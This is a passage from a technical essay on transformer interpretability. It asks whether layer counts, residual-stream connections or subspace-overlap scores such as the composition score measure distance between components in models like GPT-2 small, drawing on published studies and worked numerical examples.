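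Skean and colleagues also report a dip in "entropy" at mid-depth. Their measure describes how evenly the vectors of all tokens in a prompt spread over different directions. For two vectors of equal length at right angles, it is 1 bit. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.99, it drops to about 0.05 bits, although precise measurements can still tell them apart. A dip therefore doesn't show that information has been lost. The dip is strong in Pythia, a family of open models that predict the next token, and nearly absent in BERT, which reads text in both directions. It also appears in an image model trained to predict the next patch, but not in four image models with other training objectives. Depth alone evidently doesn't produce the dip, which Skean and colleagues attribute to training a model to predict what comes next.

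The text remains recoverable throughout, so these results are about the form in which the model stores information. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes the relationship between the signal that identifies the text and the directions the model uses for prediction as an open problem.

### How much each layer changes

Even if layers don't lose information, counting them might still measure how far a computation has progressed, but only if each layer does a similar amount of work.

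Csordás and colleagues measured how much each layer changes the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level mathematics word problems. For each layer, they divided the length of the vector it added to the residual stream by the length of the vector it received. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, fell sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. It fell partly because the residual-stream vector grows as layers add to it. Components normalise this vector before reading it, so its direction matters more than its length. An addition at right angles to the vector turns it by 5.7 degrees if it is a tenth as long, and by 1.1 degrees if it is a fiftieth as long.

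The direction of the writes also changes. In the first layer they are nearly at right angles to the existing vector, which suggests they add new information. The next few layers mostly strengthen it, and the remaining layers of the first half mostly write against it, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing features. Around the middle, the writes abruptly start to strengthen the existing vector again. The interpretation is rough because a layer can erase one feature while adding another, and the measurement combines both effects into one number.

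*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) compares layers in models trained on protein sequences. It uses a score called CKA, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs relative to one another. The layers that can be skipped with the least effect are in regions where layers are highly similar. The same may not be true of text models.

### Deleting and swapping layers

A more direct test is to remove a layer and see how the predictions change. Skip connections make this possible, since the residual stream then passes unchanged to the next layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other single layer made predictions almost imperceptibly worse.

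Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, did the same with four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and also swapped pairs of adjacent layers, using one million tokens of text and no retraining. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original models' prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Changing the first layer was again catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. In the middle layers, swapping two adjacent layers did less harm than deleting one.

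That result weakens the idea that each middle layer is one step further along. If two layers can be swapped with little effect, the second doesn't depend much on the first having run. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, went further and shuffled the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, reversed them, or ran them in parallel on the same input and averaged the results. Performance declined gradually in most cases, but running the layers in parallel badly hurt scores on GSM8K, as one would expect if arithmetic depends on intermediate results.

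Lad and colleagues proposed four stages to explain their findings. Part of their evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate vector to see what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence from Lad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens; changing the first layer breaks the model |
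| Feature engineering | builds features from context | earlier studies find that classifiers read features more easily here, while logit-lens predictions hardly improve |
| Prediction ensembling | turns features into candidate next tokens | neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | removes features that would disturb the prediction | neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

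The scheme dates from 2024 and is based on models with at most 6.9 billion weights. Lad and colleagues caution that the stages overlap and describe averages over many tokens, so a single token may go through them differently. Still, if the stages are roughly right, a three-layer gap within one stage is a different kind of distance from a three-layer gap that crosses a stage boundary.

### How much of their depth models use

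Deleting a layer shows how much the model's output depends on it, but not whether later layers use what it computed. To test this, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and measured how much the change affected what each later layer wrote to the residual stream. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later writes considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. The late layers still mattered just as much for predicting the current token, so they seem to make separate adjustments to the same prediction.

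A second version of the experiment skipped the layer only at positions up to a certain point in the text and measured the effect only at positions after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model then had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the very top. Little of what late layers write into the residual stream influences later tokens.

Csordás and colleagues found that the layers that influenced later positions were no deeper for hard problems than for easy ones. They tested mathematics problems of graded difficulty and questions that require a known number of reasoning steps, using 20 examples at each level. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extends this work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, including versions trained for long reasoning, and finds unused depth across model sizes, training methods and task demands.

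The number of layers a computation takes depends partly on how the model was trained. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports on GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on a relational reasoning task. When fine-tuning was allowed to reduce their general language ability, the models used more layers to combine information on harder problems and reached plausible answers in earlier layers on easy ones. The effect was weaker when fine-tuning preserved that ability.

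Experiments that cut layers off the end need particular care because the resulting harm doesn't measure the effect of depth alone. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) shows this in recursive models, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. Cutting their depth has a total effect of 1.43 nats (a unit of prediction error), of which the paper attributes 47.9% to the number of times blocks run, 54.8% to the way blocks build on one another, and −2.8% to distinct depth. The same interventions on ordinary transformers reverse the sign of the first component, so these percentages don't carry over to GPT-2 or Llama.

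### Whether equal layer counts mean equal change

Even within one model, some one-layer steps matter much more than others. In GPT-2 small, the step across the first layer can determine whether the model works at all, while many steps in the middle are nearly interchangeable.

Relative depth is a better guide than layer number for comparing layers between models. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the vectors at each layer of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those at each layer of a shallower 1.5-billion-parameter one. The best match for a layer was usually the one at the same relative depth. The larger model seems to spread similar work over more layers, with each doing less. This result comes from one pair of models in the same family, so it is at most suggestive for other models.

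Layer count is also easy to change without changing the computation. Inserting a layer whose write matrices are all zero between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2 small leaves every output the same, but increases the distance from layer 4 to layer 7 from three to four. The edit preserves both the order of the original layers and the Markov chain.

One could instead give each layer a length based on the size of its effect and add up the lengths between two layers. The empty layer would then add nothing. But a layer's length depends on which effect is measured. In Llama 3.1 70B, a late layer is about as long as an early one when measured by its effect on the current prediction, but it has almost no length when measured by its effect on later tokens.

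## Whether the additive residual stream puts every component next to every other

A component can read what any earlier layer wrote to the residual stream, however many layers lie between them. Counting layers leaves out this direct access, because it describes the stream as passing from one layer to the next. If distance is measured by direct access instead, almost no components in a transformer are far apart.

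### From the running sum to a graph

Virtual weights come from applying a reading matrix to the running sum. Suppose a component in layer $\ell$ reads the vector at position $i$ through a matrix $R$. Each earlier component $c$ wrote $\Delta_c(i) = W_c\,u_c(i)$, where $W_c$ is its write matrix and $u_c(i)$ is what it computed before expanding the result to 768 numbers. Leaving out constant bias terms, the later component receives

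$$\frac{R\,x_i}{\sigma_i} = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\left(R\,\mathrm{emb}(t_i) + R\,\mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c\ \text{before}\ \ell} R W_c\,u_c(i)\right)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the scaling factor from LayerNorm. The product $RW_c$ is the virtual weights of Elhage and colleagues. Between L4H11 and the keys of L7H10 it is a table of 64 by 64 numbers, and no weight from layer 5 or 6 enters into it.

These direct connections form a graph, with a dot for each component and an arrow from each one to every component that reads after it has written. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs. The 12 heads in a layer all read before any of them writes, so the 66 pairs within each layer have no arrow. Across the 12 layers, that excludes 792 pairs and leaves 9,504 with an arrow. Adding the 12 MLPs raises the number of pairs to 12,090 and the number of arrows to 11,298. The same 792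 pairs of heads are still the only ones without an arrow, because an MLP reads after the heads of its own layer have written.

The obvious distance on a graph is the hop count, the smallest number of arrows from one dot to another. Here it equals one for every connected pair, so L4H11 is as near to a head in layer 11 as to one in layer 5. Two heads in the same layer have no hop count, since no route leads up through the layers and back down. Unlike layer count, hop count does not change when an empty layer is inserted, but it cannot rank connected pairs by distance because it has only one value.

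The longest route is more informative. From L4H11 to L7H10, it has three arrows if it goes only through heads, equal to the difference in layer number. If MLPs are included, the longest route has six arrows, and there are 1,352 routes in total, one of them direct.

### Two graphs of the same computation

The layer chain and the component graph are both exact descriptions, but they have different nodes. In the chain, each node is a full state of the residual stream, so the information that L4H11 writes crosses three links to reach layer 7. In the component graph, the nodes are heads and MLPs and the residual stream connects them, so the same transfer crosses one link.

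The Telephone theorem needs Markov blankets, which only the chain provides. A Markov blanket of components between L4H11 and L7H10 would have to intercept every route from one to the other, and no set of components can do this because the direct arrow has no component on it. An argument about information at a distance therefore cannot use individual components as its variables and rely on the wiring to separate them. It has to include the full states of the residual stream, which tend to preserve all the information.

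### What the sum does not guarantee

An arrow shows that a later component receives an earlier write, but not what would happen if that write changed. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt objects to researchers who infer "the residual stream is linear" from "the residual stream is a sum", and asks what it is linear in. It is linear in the earlier outputs, each with weight 1. But if someone adds a vector $v$ to the input of layer 4, the non-linear components of layers 4 to 9 read the altered stream and write different outputs, so the vector at layer 10 does not simply change by $v$.

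Hewitt also points out that a network without skip connections is "linear" in the same empty sense. Its current vector is also a weighted sum of all earlier outputs, with weight 1 for the latest and 0 for the rest.

The objection is right that virtual weights do not predict the result of an intervention, although they do give the exact contribution of a write to a read in one particular run. But the difference between the two networks matters for questions of distance, because the weight on the arrow from layer 4 to layer 7 is zero without skip connections and one in a transformer. The arrows are real features of the architecture, but their existence does not show how much passes along them.

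### How old writes fade

LayerNorm rescales the residual stream before each component reads it, so an earlier component's write contributes less to what later components read as the stream grows. The forum post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* measures this growth in a range of models. In GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, the length of the residual-stream vector grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to a factor of $1.045^{36} \approx 4.9$. A write that is a tenth as long as the vector at layer 5 is therefore about a fiftieth as long as the vector at layer 41. A head at layer 41 would receive about a fifth of the signal from that write that a head with the same weights would receive at layer 5.

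Late components could compensate by reading with larger weights. Earlier measurements that the post cites don't suggest that they do, since the writing weights grew with depth while the reading weights stayed about the same size. The post favors the explanation that LayerNorm makes it hard for a model to cancel an old write precisely, while outweighing it only requires slightly larger new writes.

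Fading weakens the connections from older writes, which restores some sense of depth. But the rate of fading varies between models. The residual stream vectors in GPT-2 small grow faster than exponentially across layers, while those in some models from the research group EleutherAI shrink. Where they shrink, an old write that nothing has cancelled takes up a larger share of the vector in later layers.

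### Direct and total effects

Replacing a component's write and seeing what changes is the most informative way to find out how much that write matters. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) distinguish two effects of such a replacement. The direct effect is the change in the output when every other component keeps writing what it wrote before. The total effect also includes any changes in what later components write in response.

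A stream with a single number can show the difference. The number starts at 2, an early component adds 1, and a later component raises it to 3 if it is below 3.

| | Start | Early component adds | Later component adds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Early component removed, later one frozen | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Early component removed, later one free to respond | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

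The removal has a direct effect of −1 and a total effect of zero, a pattern that McGrath and colleagues call self-repair. The total effect would also be zero if the later component always subtracted whatever the early one had added, which they call erasure.

They looked for both in a language model with 7 billion weights from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at the last position with its output on a different prompt, and measured the score of the token the model had originally ranked first. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the damage should spread to later layers.

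For removals in the middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost score, so a removal that directly lowered the score by 1 point lowered it by only about 0.3 points overall. Part of the recovery came from another attention layer, layer 20 in the paper's examples, which contributed more after the output of an earlier attention layer was replaced. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the score of the top token and lowered it less after the replacement.

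Early layers showed the opposite pattern. Replacing their output had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, so nearly all of their influence passes through other components, even though each layer has an arrow straight to the model's output. This is the clearest evidence here against treating a direct arrow as nearness.

The same distinction applies to two components inside the model. Researchers could change what L4H11 writes to the residual stream only where L7H10 reads it, or change it everywhere and let the change affect layers 5 and 6 too. Both are reasonable ways to measure how strongly the heads are connected, and they may give different results.

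McGrath and colleagues also found that most later attention layers contributed almost the same amount to the output after a replacement, which suggests that a typical layer depends on few of the layers below it. They are cautious about this because a layer can use a feature without changing its own direct contribution to the top token's score. Their detailed results also come from only one model and one kind of task.

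### Layers that cancel the layer before

Later layers also respond to earlier ones in unmodified runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the directions in which layers write, using about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, layers tend to write in a direction partly opposite to that of the layer immediately before them. The average cosine between the two writes is about −0.2, and the effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the model. Layers further apart write mostly at right angles or in similar directions.

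If both writes have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. The loss differs by direction, however. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer in Llama 3.1 8B responds to small changes in its input, and found that it fully cancels some directions of the preceding write and reinforces others.

A feature written in one of the cancelled directions is available to the next layer and then disappears from the sum. Its virtual weights to later layers may still be large, but those layers also receive an equal and opposite write that cancels it. The feature is therefore out of reach two layers away, even though the hop count is still one.

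Two layers' writes could point in opposite directions without the second depending on the first. To rule this out, Patrawala and colleagues made the earlier layer's write stronger or weaker before the next layer read it. The next layer's correction grew or shrank almost in proportion.

They suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, with more context from attention, removes the wrong ones. For example, a layer might mark "202" in "1,808,202" as belonging to the hundreds, the thousands and the millions, and the next layer would remove two of those marks. They did not test this explanation directly.

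The number of corrections depends on the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newline triggers 12.4 corrections on average, while the token "sustainability" triggers 7.6. The pattern is absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so it does not affect the induction example. But a distance based on how long writes persist would differ across models and tokens.

### Which routes carry the most

Between the direct arrow and the longest route lie many others, and their contributions can be compared. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, did this for residual networks, which are image-recognition networks with the same kind of skip connection as transformers. Each module $k$ adds its output to the vector $y_{k-1}$ that it receives. If $J_k$ is the derivative of that output with respect to $y_{k-1}$, a small change in the network's input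 changes its final vector by a factor of

$$\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial y_0} = (I + J_n)(I + J_{n-1})\cdots(I + J_1)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and stands for the skip connection. Multiplying out the brackets gives $2^n$ terms, one for each way of passing through some modules and skipping the rest. With three modules there are eight paths. One skips everything, three go through one module, three go through two, and one goes through all three. This sum partly answers Hewitt's objection, because it is exact even when the modules are non-linear. It holds only for very small changes around a particular input, however.

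In a network with 54 modules, more than 95% of the paths pass through 19 to 35 modules. Veit and colleagues sampled individual paths and measured how much gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, each one carried. The gradient fell roughly exponentially with the number of modules on the path. They then multiplied the gradient per path at each length by the number of paths of that length, and found that nearly all of the gradient came from paths 5 to 17 modules long, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

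They then retrained the network on short paths alone, using a random 23 of its 54 modules for each batch of images. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, a difference that is not statistically significant.

"Short" in this result means around a dozen modules. Each path through a single module is strong, but there are only 54 such paths, so together they contribute very little. The effective distance across the network is therefore much less than its full depth but much more than one module.

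Veit and colleagues' numbers don't carry over to language models. The networks they studied have no attention, and they measured a training signal rather than the information that a trained model passes forward. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP blocks, and so about 16.8 million paths of this kind, without counting heads or token positions separately. Finding out which paths matter would require running the same experiment on GPT-2.

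### Models that change the sum

In all the networks discussed so far, an early write reaches every later layer with a weight of 1 before normalisation. Some recent language models have given this up. One alternative, called hyper-connections, widens the residual stream into several parallel streams, typically four. Each layer combines the streams into one input, distributes its output over them, and mixes them with a learned matrix. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, write out how this works over many layers. It follows from their equations that layer $L$ receives the output of an earlier layer $\ell$ multiplied by

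$$s = p_L\,H_{L-1}H_{L-2}\cdots H_{\ell+1}\,w_\ell$$

Here $w_\ell$ holds the weights layer $\ell$ uses to distribute its output over the streams, each $H$ is the mixing matrix of a layer in between, and $p_L$ holds the weights layer $L$ uses to combine the streams. The result is a single number $s$, so the virtual weights change from $RW$ to $s\,RW$. In an ordinary transformer $s$ is always 1, but with hyper-connections every intermediate layer affects it, so the distance between two layers depends on the layers between them.

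When the model can learn any mixing matrices, their effects can compound. Xie and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion weights in which the product of the matrices amplified signals by up to 3,000 times, and training became unstable. They therefore require every mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, with no negative entries and each row and column adding up to 1. A product of such matrices is also doubly stochastic, so it cannot amplify a signal without limit, and it preserves the average over the streams. DeepSeek has since used this design in its V4 models (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

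The algebra has a consequence for the Telephone theorem. If each layer keeps 90% of each of two streams and replaces the other 10% with content from the other stream, the average of the two never changes. Each layer multiplies the difference between them by 0.8, so after ten layers it has shrunk to about 11% of its original size. Depth therefore separates the average, which lasts, from the difference, which fades, but the average lasts for every feature, including a stored coin flip.

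Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, a report from the team behind the Kimi models, try to solve the problem of fading. They argue that adding up all outputs with equal weight makes the stream grow and dilutes each layer's contribution. In their design, each layer instead receives a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier outputs. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the weight that layer $\ell$ assigns to an earlier output $v_i$ as

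$$\alpha_{\ell,i} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\big(q_\ell \cdot \mathrm{norm}(v_i)\big)$$

where $q_\ell$ is a vector that the model learns for each layer, and $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales the output so that it cannot gain weight merely by being long. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

This gives each arrow a strength that a researcher can read off during a run and that need not decline with depth. If layer 20 assigned a weight of 0.5 to layer 2's output and 0.01 to layer 19's, layer 2 would be nearer in any useful sense. The order could be reversed on another token, because the weights depend on the outputs.

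Attention Residuals also change the layer chain, because later layers can reweight earlier outputs, so the vector that one layer receives no longer determines what the later layers compute. To form a Markov chain, each state has to include all the outputs so far. This list keeps every earlier output unchanged, so it preserves all information about the text even without the proof that different texts produce different vectors.

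Storing every output uses a lot of memory, so Chen and colleagues also offer a version that adds up the outputs within a block of layers and assigns one weight to the total. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with blocks of eight outputs from four transformer layers. Once a block is complete, later layers must give all eight outputs the same weight. They can still respond differently to two components in that block, but only if those components write in different directions.

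## Overlap of subspaces as distance

In an ordinary transformer, every earlier output reaches a later component with a weight of 1, so the component graph doesn't distinguish strong connections from weak ones, but the weight matrices at the two ends of a connection do. Each head reads from only some directions of the residual stream and writes to only some. A head therefore passes little information to a later head that reads few of the directions it writes to, even if they are in neighbouring layers. Components could count as close when one writes to the directions that the other reads.

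### What the coupling coefficient measures

The coupling coefficient from the induction example, $C = \lVert RW \rVert / (\lVert R \rVert\,\lVert W \rVert)$, measures this match. For two heads, $C$ is the composition score that Elhage and colleagues introduced. An earlier write can enter a later head through its keys, queries or values, and Wang scores these three channels separately. For the key channel, he takes $R$ to be the product of the later head's query and key matrices, so a key direction adds nothing to the score if no query matches it.

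Wang also proves that $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines. Any matrix splits into perpendicular input directions, each of which it maps to its own output direction with a certain strength, called a singular value. Let $p_k$ be the share of the reader's total squared strength that belongs to its $k$-th input direction, $q_\ell$ the same share for the writer's $\ell$-th output direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ the angle between the two. Then

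$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

Suppose a residual stream has four dimensions, a writer uses only the first axis, and a reader reads the first and second axes equally. The writer has one direction, with a share of 1, and the reader has two, with shares of one half each. The squared cosines between the writer's direction and the reader's two directions are 1 and 0, so $C^2 = 0.5$. If the writer pointed in a random direction instead, $C^2$ would average 0.25. Wang shows that this chance level is exactly $1/d$ in a stream with $d$ dimensions, whatever the strengths of the two matrices.

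The reader in this example receives everything the writer sends, yet $C^2$ is only 0.5, because half of the reader's sensitivity is to an axis the writer doesn't use. A reader of all four axes would also receive everything, but $C^2$ would be 0.25, the same as chance. $C$ reaches 1 only when each matrix has a single direction and the two directions coincide. Attention heads in GPT-2 small have up to 64 directions each. If one head wrote to exactly the 64-dimensional subspace that another reads, and both weighted all 64 directions equally, $C$ would be 0.125, compared with about 0.036 for chance. $C$ therefore measures how selectively two components match rather than how much of a write the reader receives.

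### Channels of one or two dimensions

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tried the composition score on heads in GPT-2 small already known to work together. Their test sentences resemble "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". A mover head in layer 9 copies a name from earlier in the text, while inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 reduce its attention to the name that occurs twice. The composition score did not reliably pick out these pairs, which often scored no higher than random ones.

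Merullo and colleagues then split each inhibition head's write matrix into its 64 directions and scored each one individually. In head L8H6, one direction's match with the mover head L9H9 scored five standard deviations above the average of the other 63. The other inhibition heads showed the same pattern. A head in layer 3 that detects repeated words reaches the inhibition heads similarly, through two directions.

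These matches affect what the model does. Merullo and colleagues measured inhibition as the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the best-matching direction from one inhibition head generally lowered this score by 7% to 14%, although L7H3 was an exception. When they moved an inhibition head's output along its one direction, the mover head switched from avoiding the first name to avoiding the second, whichever names they were. The direction evidently encodes a name's place in the list rather than the name itself.

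The formula for $C^2$ shows why comparing the full matrices can miss such a channel. Two heads with 64 directions each have 4,096 pairs of directions. If all the strengths are equal, a perfect match in one pair adds only 1/4,096 to $C^2$, less than a fifth of the chance level. Two heads can therefore be very close for one piece of information and no closer than average for everything else. A single distance between heads doesn't capture this, so it makes more sense to measure the distance from a written direction to a reader.

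The result doesn't extend to every connection. Merullo and colleagues found no low-dimensional channel into the keys of induction heads, although Wang's comparison of whole matrices ranks L4H11 first among the heads that feed those keys. This may be because the previous-token mark is spread over many directions.

### Whether strong directions should count for more

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that a few strong directions can dominate the composition score. Their alternative ignores strength and compares only the subspaces. It finds the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the closest pair at right angles to those already chosen, and so on. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between the directions in the $i$-th pair, the projection kernel for two subspaces of $m$ dimensions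 is

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_i$$

For heads in GPT-2 small, the overlap between two subspaces can range from 0 to 64. Two subspaces that share ten axes and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 10, while two random subspaces have an overlap of about 5.3 on average.

Over all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures give similar rankings, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. But their rankings of the nearest heads differ. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations are between −0.25 and 0.19.

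The projection kernel was better than the composition score at picking out heads that earlier researchers had identified using sentences like the one about John and Mary. This evidence is limited because Yamagiwa and colleagues tested only this task, and they acknowledge that the composition score may capture relationships the task doesn't involve. I don't think the kernel is simply the better measure, because it ignores the strength of each direction, and a stronger direction carries a larger signal. For a claim about distance, it would be safer to report both measures and rely only on conclusions that hold under both.

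### A map of every pair

Wang computed $C$ for every possible pair of writer and reader in seven models with up to 6.9 billion weights: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and three Pythia models. For each pair, he calculated how much $C^2$ would vary if one matrix were rotated at random. Across the models, 70% to 89% of head pairs lie at least two standard deviations from chance, averaged over the three channels. In randomly initialised models, only 2% to 3% lie that far from chance in either direction.

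Many of the trained pairs are *below* chance. Wang calls these pairs avoidant, because the later head reads directions closer to perpendicular to the earlier head's writes than random orientation would produce. In GPT-2 small, the shares are as follows:

| Where the write enters the later head | Above chance | Below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 55% | 34% |
| Queries | 61% | 27% |
| Values | 25% | 65% |

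The same two heads can thus be close through one channel and unusually far apart through another. Below-chance overlap also takes longer to develop. In Pythia-160m, 61% of head pairs overlapped more than chance in the key channel after 1,000 training steps, and none overlapped less. By step 4,000, 17% overlapped less than chance.

Each neuron reads one direction and writes one, so for a pair of neurons $C$ is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction the earlier neuron writes and the direction the later one reads. Most pairs in GPT-2 small are near chance, but 2,066 of about 623 million have a cosine of at least 0.5, where random directions would give almost none. On ordinary text, the activations of these 2,066 pairs have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs.

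Nearly half of the head pairs in GPT-2 small exceed the overlap expected from random orientation by two standard deviations, so random orientation is a weak standard. To find unusually strong connections, Wang compared each pair with other trained pairs and selected 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections. A standard clustering algorithm then grouped the heads by these connections into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the model's twelve layers.

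One of these communities is the group of thirty heads that includes all five induction heads. Freezing it removes 94.7% of GPT-2 small's advantage on repeated random text, while freezing random groups with the same number of heads in each layer removes a median of only 1.9%. Freezing just the 25 heads in the community that are not induction heads still removes 72.9%, against 2.8% for comparable random groups. Using only the weights, Wang therefore found heads that matter for copying, including heads that a search for induction behaviour would miss.

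The controls are less convincing in some of the other models. In Pythia-2.8B, the community includes 443 of 1,024 heads, and Wang could match its distribution over layers only with groups that included 222 of the same heads. Freezing those groups removed 90.5% of the advantage, nearly as much as the 97.1% removed by freezing the community. Freezing same-sized groups from outside the community removed only 2.9%, but those groups were not matched by layer. In GPT-Neo, freezing even random groups from outside the community removed 63.5%, so the test provides little evidence about that model.

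Coupling also doesn't show whether a connection is in use. Wang says his map shows potential connections, because a reader may match a writer perfectly on a text where the writer adds almost nothing.

### Whether distant layers couple more strongly

Wang concludes that communication in GPT-2 small is long-range. The median connected pair of heads is five layers apart, compared with four for all pairs that could be connected. The share of pairs with a selected connection roughly doubles at long range:

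| Layers apart | Possible pairs | Connected pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,584 | 102 | 6.4% |
| 4 | 1,152 | 65 | 5.6% |
| 7 | 720 | 83 | 11.5% |
| 10 | 288 | 40 | 13.9% |
| 11 | 144 | 18 | 12.5% |

These shares don't show that strong coupling becomes more common with depth, because Wang compared each pair only with pairs of the same type and layer separation, and selected it as a connection if $C$ was about three standard deviations above their median. If strong coupling did become more common with depth, layer count and subspace overlap would be nearly opposite measures of distance.

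Suppose, using invented numbers, that neighbouring layers had a median $C$ of 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.01, while layers ten apart had a median of 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.003. A distant pair with $C = 0.04$ would be selected because it is more than three standard deviations above the median for its distance, while a neighbouring pair with $C = 0.08$ would not be, despite coupling twice as strongly. The rising share does show that distant layers have more outliers relative to their typical variation.

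Wang's comparison with random orientation makes no such adjustment for layer separation. Heads in layers 2 to 6 couple above chance mainly with heads in the next one to three layers, so overlap there declines as layers get farther apart. But heads in layer 0 couple below chance with heads in layers 1 to 7 and strongly with those in layers 10 and 11. Heads in the last five layers mostly couple with one another below chance.

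The longest separations also involve only a few layers. Every pair eleven layers apart connects layer 0 to layer 11, and a pair ten layers apart must start in layer 0 or layer 1. Wang finds that those two layers mostly contain heads whose output many later heads read. The high shares at the bottom of the table may therefore reflect something particular to the first two layers rather than distance in general.

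Yamagiwa and colleagues found some evidence of strong long-range coupling that doesn't depend on Wang's selection. Many of the pairs with the twenty highest composition scores in each channel are far apart, including some from layer 1 to layer 11 in the value channel. The pattern is weaker with the projection kernel. Since the kernel doesn't measure strength, the long-range connections may depend on a few dominant directions.

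### Why overlap is not a metric

Overlap is one-way, and a distance based on it can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose component A writes to axis 1, component B reads axis 1 and writes to axis 2, and component C reads axis 2. If distance is one minus the coupling coefficient, the distance is 0 from A to B and from B to C, but 1 from A to C.

One could fix this by setting each link's length to minus the logarithm of its coupling and defining distance as the length of the shortest route. Strong links are then short, and adding lengths is equivalent to multiplying couplings. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality, but it is still one-way.

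A chain of strong links may carry no information from its first component to its last. Suppose A writes to axis 1, B is a head that copies axis 1 to axis 3 and axis 4 to axis 2, and C reads axis 2. The links from A to B and from B to C each have a coupling of about 0.71, so the route has a combined coupling of 0.5. But nothing from A reaches C, because B copies A's information to axis 3. A pairwise score doesn't record which of a component's inputs produces which of its outputs, so a valid route length would have to multiply the matrices themselves.

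A Telephone argument doesn't require a metric, but it does require a Markov chain or a Markov blanket, and subspace overlap provides neither. Two components with no overlap can exchange information through a third, and the residual stream carries writes past every component in between. Low overlap between two components therefore shows only that their direct connection is weak.

### Stretching the residual stream

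$C$ also depends on the scale of each axis in the residual stream. In a two-dimensional stream, a reader $R = (1, -0.5)$ receives $RW = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ from a writer that adds $W = (1, 1)$, and $C$ is about 0.32. Multiplying the first axis of the stream by 10 and dividing the reader's first weight by 10 to compensate changes the writer to $(10, 1)$ and the reader to $(0.1, -0.5)$. The reader still receives 0.5, but $C$ falls to about 0.10.

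Stretching can also reverse which of two writers is closer to a reader. For the same reader, a writer on the first axis has $C = 0.89$ and a writer on the second has $C = 0.45$. After stretching, the first has $C = 0.20$ and the second has $C = 0.98$, although the signal from each writer to the reader is unchanged.

Yamagiwa and colleagues list this dependence among the weaknesses of the composition score, but their kernel doesn't remove it. The kernel ignores the strength of each direction but still depends on the angles between directions, which can change when the stream is stretched. For single directions, the kernel is $C^2$, so in the first example it falls from 0.10 to about 0.01.

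LayerNorm prevents engineers from stretching the stream of a real transformer without affecting its outputs. If they could, $C$ would be meaningless. Consider the vectors $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$, which both have length 5. Multiplying the first axis by 10 changes their lengths to about 30.3 and 40.1, so LayerNorm would divide them by different numbers instead of the same one. Since the weights are the same for every input, no change to them can correct both vectors.

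A rewriting of the stream can therefore leave the outputs unchanged only if it multiplies every vector's length by the same factor, which limits it to rotations and reflections, combined at most with a uniform change of scale. All of these preserve angles, and the scale factors cancel in $C$, so $C$ stays the same. $C$ is thus a property of the model and not of how its weights are written, as the fourth test requires.

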